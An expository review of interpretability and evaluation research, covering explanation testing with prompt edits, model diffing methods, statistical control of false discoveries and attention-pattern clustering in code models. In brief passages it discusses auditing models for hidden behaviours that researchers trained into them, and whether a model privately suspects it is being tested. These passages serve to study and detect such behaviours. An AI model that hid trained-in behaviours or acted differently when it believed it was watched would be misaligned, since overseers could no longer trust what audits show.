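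In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had slightly favoured the right answer.

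Similar tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for those concepts. In CHIVE's cases, by contrast, the cause of the behaviour is in the conversation, where Opus can read it.

They see the result as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model privately suspects that someone is testing it. The lack of causal statements in the descriptions supports this view. But the experiment can't rule out that a tool that adds nothing to an informative conversation could still help when the conversation contains no clues.

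Defenders of these tools also argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two older versions of Opus only a description of the behaviour. In each case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the argument, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

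The comparison also lacks an explanation known to be good, which should raise the score if the test can detect good explanations. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check with bad explanations by making a model justify an answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. CHIVE's own explanations could serve as the good ones, but only on new edits, because they already include the results of the old edits. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best achievable score, and some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

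### Training models to predict the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to judge claims about their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both models improved substantially on investigations held out from training and came within 0.03 ROC-AUC of Opus 4.8. The held-out investigations included conversations from an automated auditing tool that had contributed no training data. The larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger investigator.

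Another test used hints, which did not appear in training. Each prompt contained either the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute or a cue such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. Removing it did change the answer in half of the cases, so the published error rates imply the following accuracies.

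| | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 59% | 72% | 80% |

All four accuracies rose, though Qwen3.5-397B improved little on users' opinions because it still almost always answered "no".

The models didn't need special knowledge of themselves to make these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

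Training the Qwen models to write explanations worked less well. Before training, their explanations did not help other models predict the claims. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues report that models' explanations of themselves do help predict their behaviour on changed prompts, and help more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. A model that classifies patients can name the few features it considered, while CHIVE selects surprising behaviour. In one CHIVE example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, reasoning that it had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

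### Condensing many edits into a written summary

A CHIVE explanation usually concerns one prompt. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) tries to summarise the effects of edits across many prompts. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces a single concept in a prompt, for example by changing "man" to "woman" along with the pronouns. The summary, called a constitution, lists strategies that do or don't bring about a chosen behaviour.

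They studied three behaviours: language models answering in fewer than 50 words, language models getting maths problems wrong, and image generators producing pictures that don't match the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash edits the prompts, and an automatic check records which edits succeed. A language model drafts the list from these results. With different instructions, the same model then uses the list to predict whether each edit succeeded, and its mistakes guide the next draft. Over several rounds, the method selects the list that best supports predictions, so its training objective is close to counterfactual simulatability.

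The first validation measured those predictions on held-out edits. Between the first and final drafts, accuracy rose from 55% to 69% for maths problems given to OpenAI's o4-mini and from about 81% to 92% for the three image generators. It did not change for three of the seven models in the word-count task. The comparison doesn't include predictions made without a list, so it doesn't give the simulatability gain. Even the first drafts reached 87% to 97% on the word-count task, perhaps because it is easy to guess that adding "answer in one sentence" will shorten an answer.

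The second validation tested whether the list helps change behaviour. Gemini edited each new prompt up to four times, using either the final list or only a general description of the goal.

| Goal | Models | Success without the list | Success with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 7 | 26–34% | 49–93% |
| Wrong maths answers | 4 | 10–23% | 47–87% |
| Mismatched images | 3 | 71–91% | 87–99% |

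Kalibhat and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.86 times. This is a relative increase, so the success rate with the list was on average 2.86 times the rate without it. The increases range from 9% to 768%, and the largest is for o4-mini on maths, where the success rate without the list was only 10%. The average gain was about 40 percentage points, a measure that is less affected by low starting rates.

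These gains show that the list helps Gemini edit prompts, but they are weaker evidence that it describes a particular model. The general description of the word-count task did not mention the 50-word limit, so a list that recommended asking for short answers would have helped with any model. For GPT-5-nano on this task, a measure of how much the prompts repeat each other rose from 0.03 to 0.35, which suggests that Gemini reused a few successful edits, although Kalibhat and colleagues say that the edited prompts stayed diverse. A stricter comparison would give Gemini a list learned from a different model. If that list worked equally well, the original list would mostly describe the task.

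### Pooling effects from single questions

A written summary does not measure how large an effect is across a dataset or how much it varies. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model to estimate effects across questions, in order to test whether models' explanations mention what influences their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of its answers. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

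In their main experiments, Matton and colleagues used a language model to edit one concept at a time in 30 questions from a test of social bias, and collected 50 answers to each version. Estimating each effect separately from so few answers gives noisy results, but combining all the questions into one estimate hides real differences between them. A Bayesian hierarchical model compromises between these two approaches, a method known as partial pooling.

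For each edit, the model describes the log-odds of an answer, compared with a baseline answer, as

log-odds = α + βI

where I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, so β is the effect of the edit. Each β comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that all concepts in the same category share, such as those describing people's identity. The data from all questions determine σ, which then limits how far each separate estimate can stray from zero.

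In a simplified calculation, if one question alone gives an effect of b with a standard error of s, the pooled estimate is roughly b × σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is the typical size of effects in the category. Suppose b is 1.2 and s is 0.6. If effects in the category are typically small, with σ = 0.3, the pooled estimate is 1.2 × 0.09/0.45 = 0.24. If they are typically large, with σ = 1.8, it is 1.2 × 3.24/3.60 = 1.08. The same result from one question counts for more when related edits also have large effects.

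Matton and colleagues set the mean to 0 because a concept such as gender may favour the first person in one question and the second in another. The model therefore estimates the typical size of the effects in a category but not their overall direction, much as the mean absolute SHAP value does. To estimate a pattern effect, researchers could replace the 0 with an unknown mean μ for each category. Then μ would be the average effect on the log-odds, and σ would measure how much the effect varies between questions.

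The results also depend on how concepts are grouped into categories. A language model generated 40 categories for the bias questions, but most contained too few concepts, so Matton and colleagues merged them into three. Race and wealth both became part of "identity". If only race affected the answers, pooling the two would make wealth appear more influential than it was and race less influential.

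A second hierarchical model pools the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. This correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5 (90% credible interval 0.42 to 1.00), 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.28 to 0.91) and 0.56 for GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86). Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's explanations were the most faithful, but the intervals overlap so much that the evidence for this ranking is weak.

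### When prediction and explanation come apart

A good predictor may not need an explanation. The trained Qwen models judged claims roughly as well as Opus without giving reasons, and Opus already scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. A gain of zero can therefore mean either that an explanation is wrong or that it repeats information the predictor already had. Normalising the gain corrects for limited room to improve, but not for redundant information. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem more directly in a version of their experiment in which Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. They looked only at claims to which Opus had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the tools still didn't help.

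A true explanation can also fail to help a predictor that cannot use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's full set of weights, which describes the model perfectly but tells a person almost nothing. They accept this because they want explanations that people can use. Mayne and colleagues average over five predictors so that no single one decides the result. But an average can hide opposite effects, such as those of the trained Qwen explanations on weak and strong predictors, so researchers should also report the results for each predictor.

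A false explanation can also raise accuracy. In the invented support requests, mentioning money had no effect on answer length, but 68% of requests that mentioned money got short answers, against 32% of those that didn't. Half of all answers were short, so a predictor with no other information would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Given the false explanation that mentioning money shortens answers, it would be right 68% of the time, a gain of 18 points. The explanation would fail on requests edited to remove the mention of money without changing their length.

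This is a reason to prefer controlled edits over the real cases that Mayne and colleagues use, which differ from the original in one or two features. They object that editing one concept at a time misses combinations and can produce impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. CHIVE shows that edits can test combinations when an agent thinks of them, as one did with "max" and "min".

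Finally, testing an explanation on small edits to one prompt gives little evidence that it holds more widely. The experiments with randomNum show what misled Gemma in one script, but not how often parameter names mislead it in code generally. Chen and colleagues also score an explanation's generality, which is higher when the explanation implies answers to more varied questions. For example, "all birds can fly" covers more than "eagles can fly". However, a language model derives these questions from the explanation, so they aren't a sample of what people ask. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing the original input too much, because the predictor then has to guess at the model's knowledge of the world. If a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, predicting how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill requires knowing the weight it would give for a dollar bill.

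CHIVE's agent sometimes checks other prompts itself. For example, one model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. The agent found the same substitution in other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. To test the claim about parameter names on other prompts, researchers could collect many scripts with functions like randomNum, rename the parameters in each, and pool the effects with a hierarchical model.

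## Differences between two models, with a simple baseline

Developers often want to know how a new model differs from the one it replaces, including in ways nobody thought to test. Model diffing methods give two models the same prompts, collect the answers, and return hypotheses such as "model A uses tables more than model B". Each hypothesis is a pattern explanation whose scope is the set of prompts. It contains no word scores, so LIME and SHAP can't serve as baselines. A suitable baseline produces the same kind of hypothesis more simply, such as by having a language model read the answers and list the differences.

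Both models answer the same prompts, so a gap between them can't come from differences in the prompts. The gap is the effect of switching models on these prompts, although a switch may change the training data, size and settings at once.

### Two ways to find differences

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a four-step language-model baseline with a method based on sparse autoencoder features. The researchers collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts.

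1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, such as "model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, turns each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and clusters similar descriptions. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
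4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's descriptions named. It drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

In the other method, Llama 3.3 70B reads every prompt and answer, and a sparse autoencoder identifies which of Llama's features are active on the answer. The method selects features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's. Gemini then describes these features and condenses the descriptions into hypotheses. Llama serves only as a reader, so neither method examines the internals of the models being compared.

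### Grading the hypotheses

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judges the hypotheses. Given a hypothesis and two answers in random order, it picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It isn't told which model the hypothesis names. It first checks each hypothesis on the original answers, and the acceptance rate is the share it accepts. It then applies the accepted hypotheses to 500 new prompts, which gives two measures.

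- Frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the answers.
- Accuracy, a, is the share of those prompts on which it picks the model that the hypothesis names. Guessing would give 50%.

An earlier score was the share of prompts on which the judge picked the right model minus the share on which it picked the wrong one, or f × (2a − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that a behaviour with 10% frequency (f) and 100% accuracy (a) scores 0.1, and so does one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy. The first could be a rare but dangerous fault, while the second barely distinguishes the models. Averaged SHAP scores had the same problem.

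Three other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Abstraction scores range from low for claims about punctuation to high for claims about how a model reasons.

### Results for three pairs of models

The first pair was Qwen-2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that the copy gave harmful advice. Only the baseline detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, which a direct count confirmed (68 tokens on average, compared with 496 for the original). The sparse autoencoder method detected more of the financial content, such as the promotion of rapid growth strategies.

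The second pair was Gemma-2-9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, and both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the copy made the assumption on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to trigger it. When they collected 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. Because the planted pattern hardly occurred on the WildChat prompts, we can conclude little about either method from its failure to find the pattern.

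The third pair was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods reported that the newer preview release used more tables, and a count found tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older release. Only the sparse autoencoder method explicitly reported more mathematical notation, which a count also confirmed.

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
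| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Baseline | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives questionable advice as an overconfident, simple solution | Sparse autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Baseline | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | Baseline | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview uses more table syntax (pipes and hyphens) | Sparse autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

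Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the first two pairs. On the Gemini releases, the sparse autoencoder method averaged 72% and the baseline 63%. The sparse autoencoder method also scored slightly higher for interest on Qwen (2.7 against 2.2). The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract on every pair (average scores of 3.8 to 4.3, against 2.4 to 3.5), and its acceptance rate was usually higher.

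Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform comparably overall, which seems fair. More abstract descriptions aren't always better, because judging whether text is "organised" is more subjective than counting pipes and hyphens. The result still matters for the sparse autoencoder method, because a more complicated method needs to find something that the simple one misses, and here it found a few low-level patterns.

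### How evenly matched the methods were

Both methods worked from the same answers. Kempf and colleagues had the sparse autoencoder method produce 40 hypotheses instead of its usual 10, to bring its output closer to the baseline's, and had Gemini put them into the same format. One of the team, Neel Nanda, had helped develop the original sparse autoencoder method, so they had little reason to handicap it.

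The baseline is simple in design but may not be cheaper than the competing method. It needs a call to Gemini for every prompt, while the competing method needs a model with 70 billion parameters to read 2,000 texts. The paper does not report the cost of either.

The grading may favour each method in a different way. The judge removes rejected hypotheses before measuring accuracy, so a method with a low acceptance rate is scored without its worst hypotheses. The averages for the sparse autoencoder method on Gemma cover only 15 hypotheses, probably because the judge rejected the others. The baseline starts by using Gemini to compare two answers, which is almost the same task that Gemini performs as judge. This overlap may explain part of the baseline's high acceptance rate, and a judge from another developer would help to rule this out.

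### Differences that come from sampling

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its output probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt vary. Many differences between single answers from two models are therefore due to chance. If a cluster contains 20 such differences, each equally likely to point to either model, there is a 26% chance that at least 13 point to the same model, which is enough to pass the 65% rule. For a cluster of 200, the chance of passing is less than 1 in 10,000. The test on new prompts is therefore most important for small clusters.

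*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spotlight, a method for separating systematic differences from random variation. It compares two groups of texts, from two models or two prompts, by searching for token patterns, which are sets of tokens that occur together more often in one group than in the other. A person then reads examples to work out what each pattern means. For instance, {He, he} in stories about a doctor might point to a shift in the doctor's gender.

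To choose a search algorithm, they tested algorithms on generated texts with planted differences. In the simplest benchmark, they took stories about male doctors and changed pronouns so that half the doctors were male in one group and 60% to 90% were male in the other. Premise, the algorithm they chose, missed the difference between 50% and 80% with 10 stories per group but found it with 50 or more. GPT-4o, given only the first two sentences of each story, found it with 10, 50 and 100 stories but missed it with 150 and 200.

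Premise's failure with 10 stories is reasonable. If 8 of 10 doctors are male in one group and 5 of 10 in the other, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.35. With the same proportions in groups of 50, p is about 0.003. Premise also missed the 60% version with 100 stories per group, where p is about 0.2. The benchmark counted a method as successful if it reported a gendered pronoun and did not penalise false patterns, so it rewarded guessing from small samples.

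The other benchmarks were harder. One replaced phrases of up to ten tokens to make formal emails informal. When patterns had to match exactly, Premise's F1 score, which combines the share of its patterns that were right with the share of planted patterns it found, was only 0.37, and the other algorithms scored 0. When partial matches counted, 90% of Premise's patterns were right and it found 70% of the planted ones. In the third benchmark, which changed the sentiment of film reviews, Premise missed many rarer patterns.

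Spotlight compared sets of 500 stories, one set for each prompt and model. Llama 2 made the doctor male in 499 stories when the prompt named "Dr. Smith", but in only 132 when the prompt gave no name. Dr. Li had oatmeal for breakfast in none of GPT-3.5-turbo's stories and in 305 of GPT-4o-mini's. These results are reliable for the individual prompts, but they don't show how the models write stories in general.

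Whether to collect several answers per prompt depends on the claim. With n prompts and m answers per model to each, the variance of the average difference between the models is

(τ² + s²/m) / n

where τ² is how much the true difference varies between prompts and s² is the variance that sampling adds to the difference for one prompt. If researchers can afford a fixed number of answers, this is smallest when m is 1. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts was therefore an efficient choice for claims about WildChat as a whole. But it can't show which prompts cause a behaviour, and it can easily miss behaviour that is rare. The fine-tuned Gemma assumed a female user in 30% of its answers to a request for safety tips for Morocco, so a single answer would miss the assumption 70% of the time.

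People also mistake random variation for patterns. In a user study of Spotlight, 47 crowdworkers compared two groups of ten short texts about a harvest. All the texts came from the same prompt, and the only systematic difference was that Hedderich and colleagues had changed the crops in one group. Without help, 25% of participants noticed the difference in crops, while 54% reported other differences, such as farm size or machinery. Showing participants the pattern {maize, beans} significantly raised the share who found the real difference, but 43% still reported false ones. The study tested whether a correct hint helps, so it doesn't show how people would cope with a list that includes false patterns.

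Comparing how well two models predict existing text avoids random variation in their answers. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) recorded the probability that each model gave to every word in a set of documents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these probabilities and the words' contexts to find groups of words that one model predicts better. For example, larger models predicted archaic spellings better. But the method requires access to probabilities and doesn't show what the models would write. Tjuatja and Neubig also used the same text to train the autoencoder and to select the groups with large differences, so the differences would probably be smaller on new text.

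### Testing the hypotheses statistically

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use language models to search for patterns in one target model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns these methods reported were false.

Their remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding hypotheses and the other half on testing them. They avoid the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that UNMASK used, because its guarantee doesn't cover every way in which hypotheses can overlap, as "shorter answers" and "less detail" do. Instead they convert each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that grows as p falls. One conversion is e = 0.5/√p. If there are K hypotheses and at most a share α of the accepted ones should be false on average, the rule accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values for the largest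 k that satisfies

k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

Suppose K is 10 and α is 0.1, so the product of k and the e-value must reach 100. A p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50, which is enough only if at least two hypotheses have p-values that low. A single hypothesis would need a p-value of 0.000025, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept it at 0.01. A somewhat less strict version of this rule reduced the share of false patterns to about the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Madras and colleagues recover some of that loss with a procedure that doesn't fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

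*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) builds similar testing into model diffing. The method groups prompts by topic, and for each group a language model proposes one hypothesis from about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model uses the hypothesis to guess which of the two compared models wrote answers to new prompts, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure determines which hypotheses pass. Each hypothesis costs about $0.09 on average. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs for each of three kinds of change to a Llama model.

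| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Prompts about people and other entities (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making it forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is encouraging because the method reported no differences where it found no evidence for them. The ten hypotheses in the same row show why researchers should try several sets of prompts. After unlearning Harry Potter, the model completed sentences about unrelated people less accurately.

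A hypothesis can pass the test even if part of it is false. When Pope and colleagues planted personas by adding an instruction to one copy of a model, almost every group of prompts gave a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% gave one that matched the persona. The others typically described related but vaguer traits, yet using them to rank a pair of answers, one from each model, still put the right model's answer first 90% of the time. According to one hypothesis, the model trained on reasoning reasons step by step and stresses ethical limits. The visible steps alone could be enough to identify the model, so researchers would need to test the ethical claim separately.

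### What inside the models produced the difference

Confirming that two models' outputs differ does not show what caused the difference. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a model, it drifted towards topics such as Albania and the USSR. Albania's capital, Tirana, was among the edited facts, so they suspect spillover from the edits. Researchers could test this by editing facts about another country and checking whether the model drifts towards that country instead. A positive result would link the drift to the edits but would not show which components changed.

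Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explaining such changes requires comparing the two models' internals. A word that scores highly in both models does little to explain why their answers differ. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want researchers to apply the same explanation method to both models under matched conditions and explain the difference. Their ten criteria include causal tests and placebo controls, which check whether an unrelated change would have produced the same explanation. They argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because it finds changes only after they have happened. Their case for comparison is convincing, but they give no evidence that internal explanations would predict such changes.

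Their own experiment shows how hard these criteria are to meet. They used 15 prompts to compare a small 24-layer Qwen model with a copy that gave harmful medical advice after fine-tuning. The two models' activations differed most at the third-to-last layer. When they replaced the copy's activations at that layer with the original's, the copy's answers became more like the original's.

This is weaker evidence about that layer than it seems. If the replacement covers every token, it amounts to running the first 22 layers of the original model followed by the last two layers of the copy. The answers would then become more similar even if the harmful change were in a much earlier layer, such as layer 5. To single out the third-to-last layer, researchers would have to replace only what that layer adds, then compare the result with the same replacement at other layers. The experiment also measured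 how similar the answers were in meaning, not whether the advice was safe.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a classifier on the copy's activations at this layer to distinguish the two models' answers, then shifted those activations away from the side the classifier associated with the copy. In the example they show, the advice became more reasonable. But the classifier could have used any difference between the answers, including their length, which fell sharply when Qwen was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A useful control would be another copy, fine-tuned on sound medical advice of the same length and style. Internal changes that appear in both fine-tuned copies could not explain why only one gives harmful advice.

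## Recurring attention patterns in code models

Researchers can also look for recurring patterns inside a single model and ask whether they are connected with its mistakes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention patterns, the grids of weights that attention heads give to tokens. The paper's tool, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), treats each grid as a greyscale image. The researchers applied it to the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open family of models for writing code.

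Researchers already knew some of the shapes in these grids. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, produce diagonal lines. Heads that attend to one rare token from many positions produce vertical stripes. Researchers had mostly found such shapes by eye or with hand-written rules, which is impractical for a model with 1,920 heads.

Katzy and colleagues chose Java because a parser can find thousands of places in real files that pose the same task, such as closing a bracket. They chose StarCoder2 because its developers disclosed its training data, which let Katzy and colleagues test the model on code outside that data.

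### From attention grids to clusters

The method has six steps.

1. Delete 3 to 10 tokens at a random place in a code file, cut the context to 256 tokens and have StarCoder2 fill the gap. Each head gives a grid of 256 by 256 weights, so one run gives 720 grids for the 3B model, 1,152 for the 7B model and 1,920 for the 15B model. Keep a quarter of the heads from each layer, and only runs in which the model's prediction was correct.
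2. Take the natural logarithm of the weights.
3. Cut each grid into patches of 32 by 32. Discard those above the diagonal, which are empty because a token can't attend to later ones, and hide half of the rest. Train a vision transformer, a network designed for images, to reconstruct the hidden patches from the visible ones.
4. Run StarCoder2 on 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, and use the trained network to summarise every grid as 512 numbers.
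5. For each head separately, compress the summaries to 8 numbers and group similar ones into clusters.
6. Train a classifier to predict from the clusters whether StarCoder2's answer is correct.

The logarithm enlarges the differences between small weights, which matters because a few tokens receive most of the attention. Weights of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.001 become about −0.1, −4.6 and −6.9. Without the logarithm, the network failed to reconstruct the hidden patches.

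In nine of the tasks, the model must supply an identifier, a literal value (boolean, string or number), an operator (boolean, mathematical or assignment), a closing bracket or a line ending. The tenth uses gaps at random places, and the eleventh replaces the code with random tokens.

A cluster turns a vague shape into a test b(x) of whether a head's attention grid for input x falls into that cluster. The clusters have no names, so a person has to look at examples from each one to describe what those examples have in common.

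### Reconstruction and transfer to other models

Katzy and colleagues trained one AP-MAE for each StarCoder2 model. On grids from the model it was trained on, each AP-MAE had an average reconstruction loss between 0.0071 and 0.0076 (lower is better). They describe this as high accuracy, and their published example shows the main lines restored.

The loss is hard to interpret without a reference value. In the published example, the version without the logarithm had a lower loss (0.0005 against 0.0033) even though its hidden patches came out visibly corrupted. Katzy and colleagues point out that the two losses are on different scales. A useful reference would be the loss from filling each hidden patch with the average values for its position in the grid, but they don't report this.

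Attention grids of the same length have the same dimensions, so an AP-MAE trained on one model can process grids from another. Between the 3B and 7B models, the loss was 0.0076 in one direction and 0.0078 in the other, an increase of at most about 10%. Between the 15B model and either smaller one, the loss was 0.0093 to 0.0101, an increase of roughly 20% to 40%.

Katzy and colleagues call the increase minor because the losses are often within one standard deviation of each other. But those standard deviations seem to measure how much the loss varies from grid to grid, and a real shift in the average can be smaller than that. The models not seen in training also belong to the same family as the one used in training. The results support transfer between StarCoder2 models of similar size, but Katzy and colleagues did not test whether clusters or correctness classifiers transfer.

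### Three claims about a pattern

The statement "This head often produces squares when the model gets a line ending wrong" could mean that the squares recur, that they are correlated with errors, or that they help cause the errors, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the AP-MAE study shows |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern recurs | The same clusters appear on new data | Examples that look alike, but no measure of stability |
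| It goes with errors | It predicts errors better than chance and better than simple predictors | Better than chance, with no comparison to simple predictors |
| It contributes to errors | Ablation changes accuracy more than ablating matched random heads does, and does so because of the pattern | Ablating selected heads has a larger effect than ablating random ones, but the pattern's own effect is untested |

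### Stability on new code

Katzy and colleagues assessed the clusters by eye. Five grids from one cluster all had diagonal bands, although their position and strength varied. Other clusters contained vertical stripes, and two contained squares with bright diagonals, a shape the researchers believe nobody had documented. When they fed the model random tokens, the squares did not appear, but one grid closely resembled the diagonal bands. Bands can therefore arise from meaningless input. The squares may depend on real code, but a handful of images is weak evidence.

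The same shape can also appear in several clusters. For example, similar squares of different sizes ended up in different clusters because the network encodes the whole image rather than its parts. A head with many clusters may therefore have only a few kinds of pattern.

To measure stability, researchers could divide the code by project into three sets. They would cluster the first two sets separately, use each grouping to assign the files in the third set to clusters, and check how often the two groupings agree. They would need to correct for chance agreement. If each grouping has two clusters and puts 80% of files in the larger one, two unrelated groupings would agree by chance on about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of files.

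Some attention heads may not have distinct patterns. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a tool for viewing their behaviour on ordinary text. One head's activations formed three clearly separate groups, in which the head connected the two halves of a year, the parts of a long word, or a line break and the previous one. Another head's activations formed a continuous cloud. A clustering algorithm might still divide such a cloud, but the boundaries could change with each new sample.

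Researchers had previously studied the first of these heads only for its role in measuring line width, and its other two behaviours showed up on a broader range of text. Clusters found in 256-token pieces of Java may similarly describe only part of what a StarCoder2 head does.

### Predicting errors

The classifier in the last step is a set of decision trees. It receives one cluster label per head, or 720 to 1,920 labels. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task except random tokens, where no answer is correct. They measured each classifier's accuracy by cross-validation, which tests it on inputs left out of training.

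Each task had equal numbers of inputs that StarCoder2 got right and wrong, so chance accuracy is 50% for all ten tasks. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for identifiers, boolean literals and string literals, about the same as for gaps at random places. It was highest for line endings, at just over 70% with the 15B model, and the other tasks fell in between.

Even 55% is unlikely to be luck, because the standard error with 10,000 test inputs is about half a percentage point. The clusters are therefore associated with errors on inputs the classifier had not seen. This is also indirect evidence that some clusters recur, although the clustering included the test inputs.

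The classifier would be less useful in ordinary use, where most answers may be correct. Suppose StarCoder2 gets 90% of line endings right, and the classifier is right about 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier would flag 70 of the 100 errors but also 270 of the 900 correct answers, so 79% of its warnings would be false. It would be right 70% of the time overall, while always guessing "correct" would be right 90% of the time.

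The result for line endings may also have a simple explanation. The right answer in this task is apparently always a line ending, so any other output is an error. If so, the classifier only had to detect whether StarCoder2 was about to end the line, which a program could do almost perfectly by reading the output. The lower accuracies on tasks with varied answers, such as identifiers, are probably a better guide to how much attention patterns reveal about errors.

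### Comparisons that would be fair

Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare AP-MAE with image-recognition methods that need less compute, such as convolutional networks, because they wanted to study how varied the patterns are. They also note that researchers have no formal account of what counts as a task for a model or how tasks generalise, and that the field needs a more detailed taxonomy of attention patterns. A benchmark would need agreed categories to score the clusters against.

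They did not run the following comparisons either, so these are proposals. Each predictor would get the same inputs and training-test split as the AP-MAE classifier.

| Proposed predictor | Conclusion if it did as well as AP-MAE |
|---|---|
| The probability StarCoder2 gives to its chosen token | The clusters add little to the model's own confidence |
| Simple statistics for each head, such as the share of attention on the first token | The vision transformer is unnecessary for predicting errors |
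| A linear classifier on StarCoder2's raw activations | Attention grids have no advantage over other internal signals |
| Properties of the code, such as the position of the gap | The clusters may only reflect which inputs are difficult |

Another useful statistic is the entropy of a head's attention, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the weight on token i. It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and highest when the head spreads it evenly. If the same kind of decision trees matched AP-MAE's accuracy using several such statistics, there would be little reason to train an image model for this purpose.

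The model's confidence is a strong baseline for predicting errors, even though it can mislead. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, notes that token probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. But confidence can still predict errors well if wrong answers usually get lower probabilities than right ones. Researchers should also test whether adding the attention clusters to the confidence score improves its predictions, since even a weak signal can help if it adds new information.

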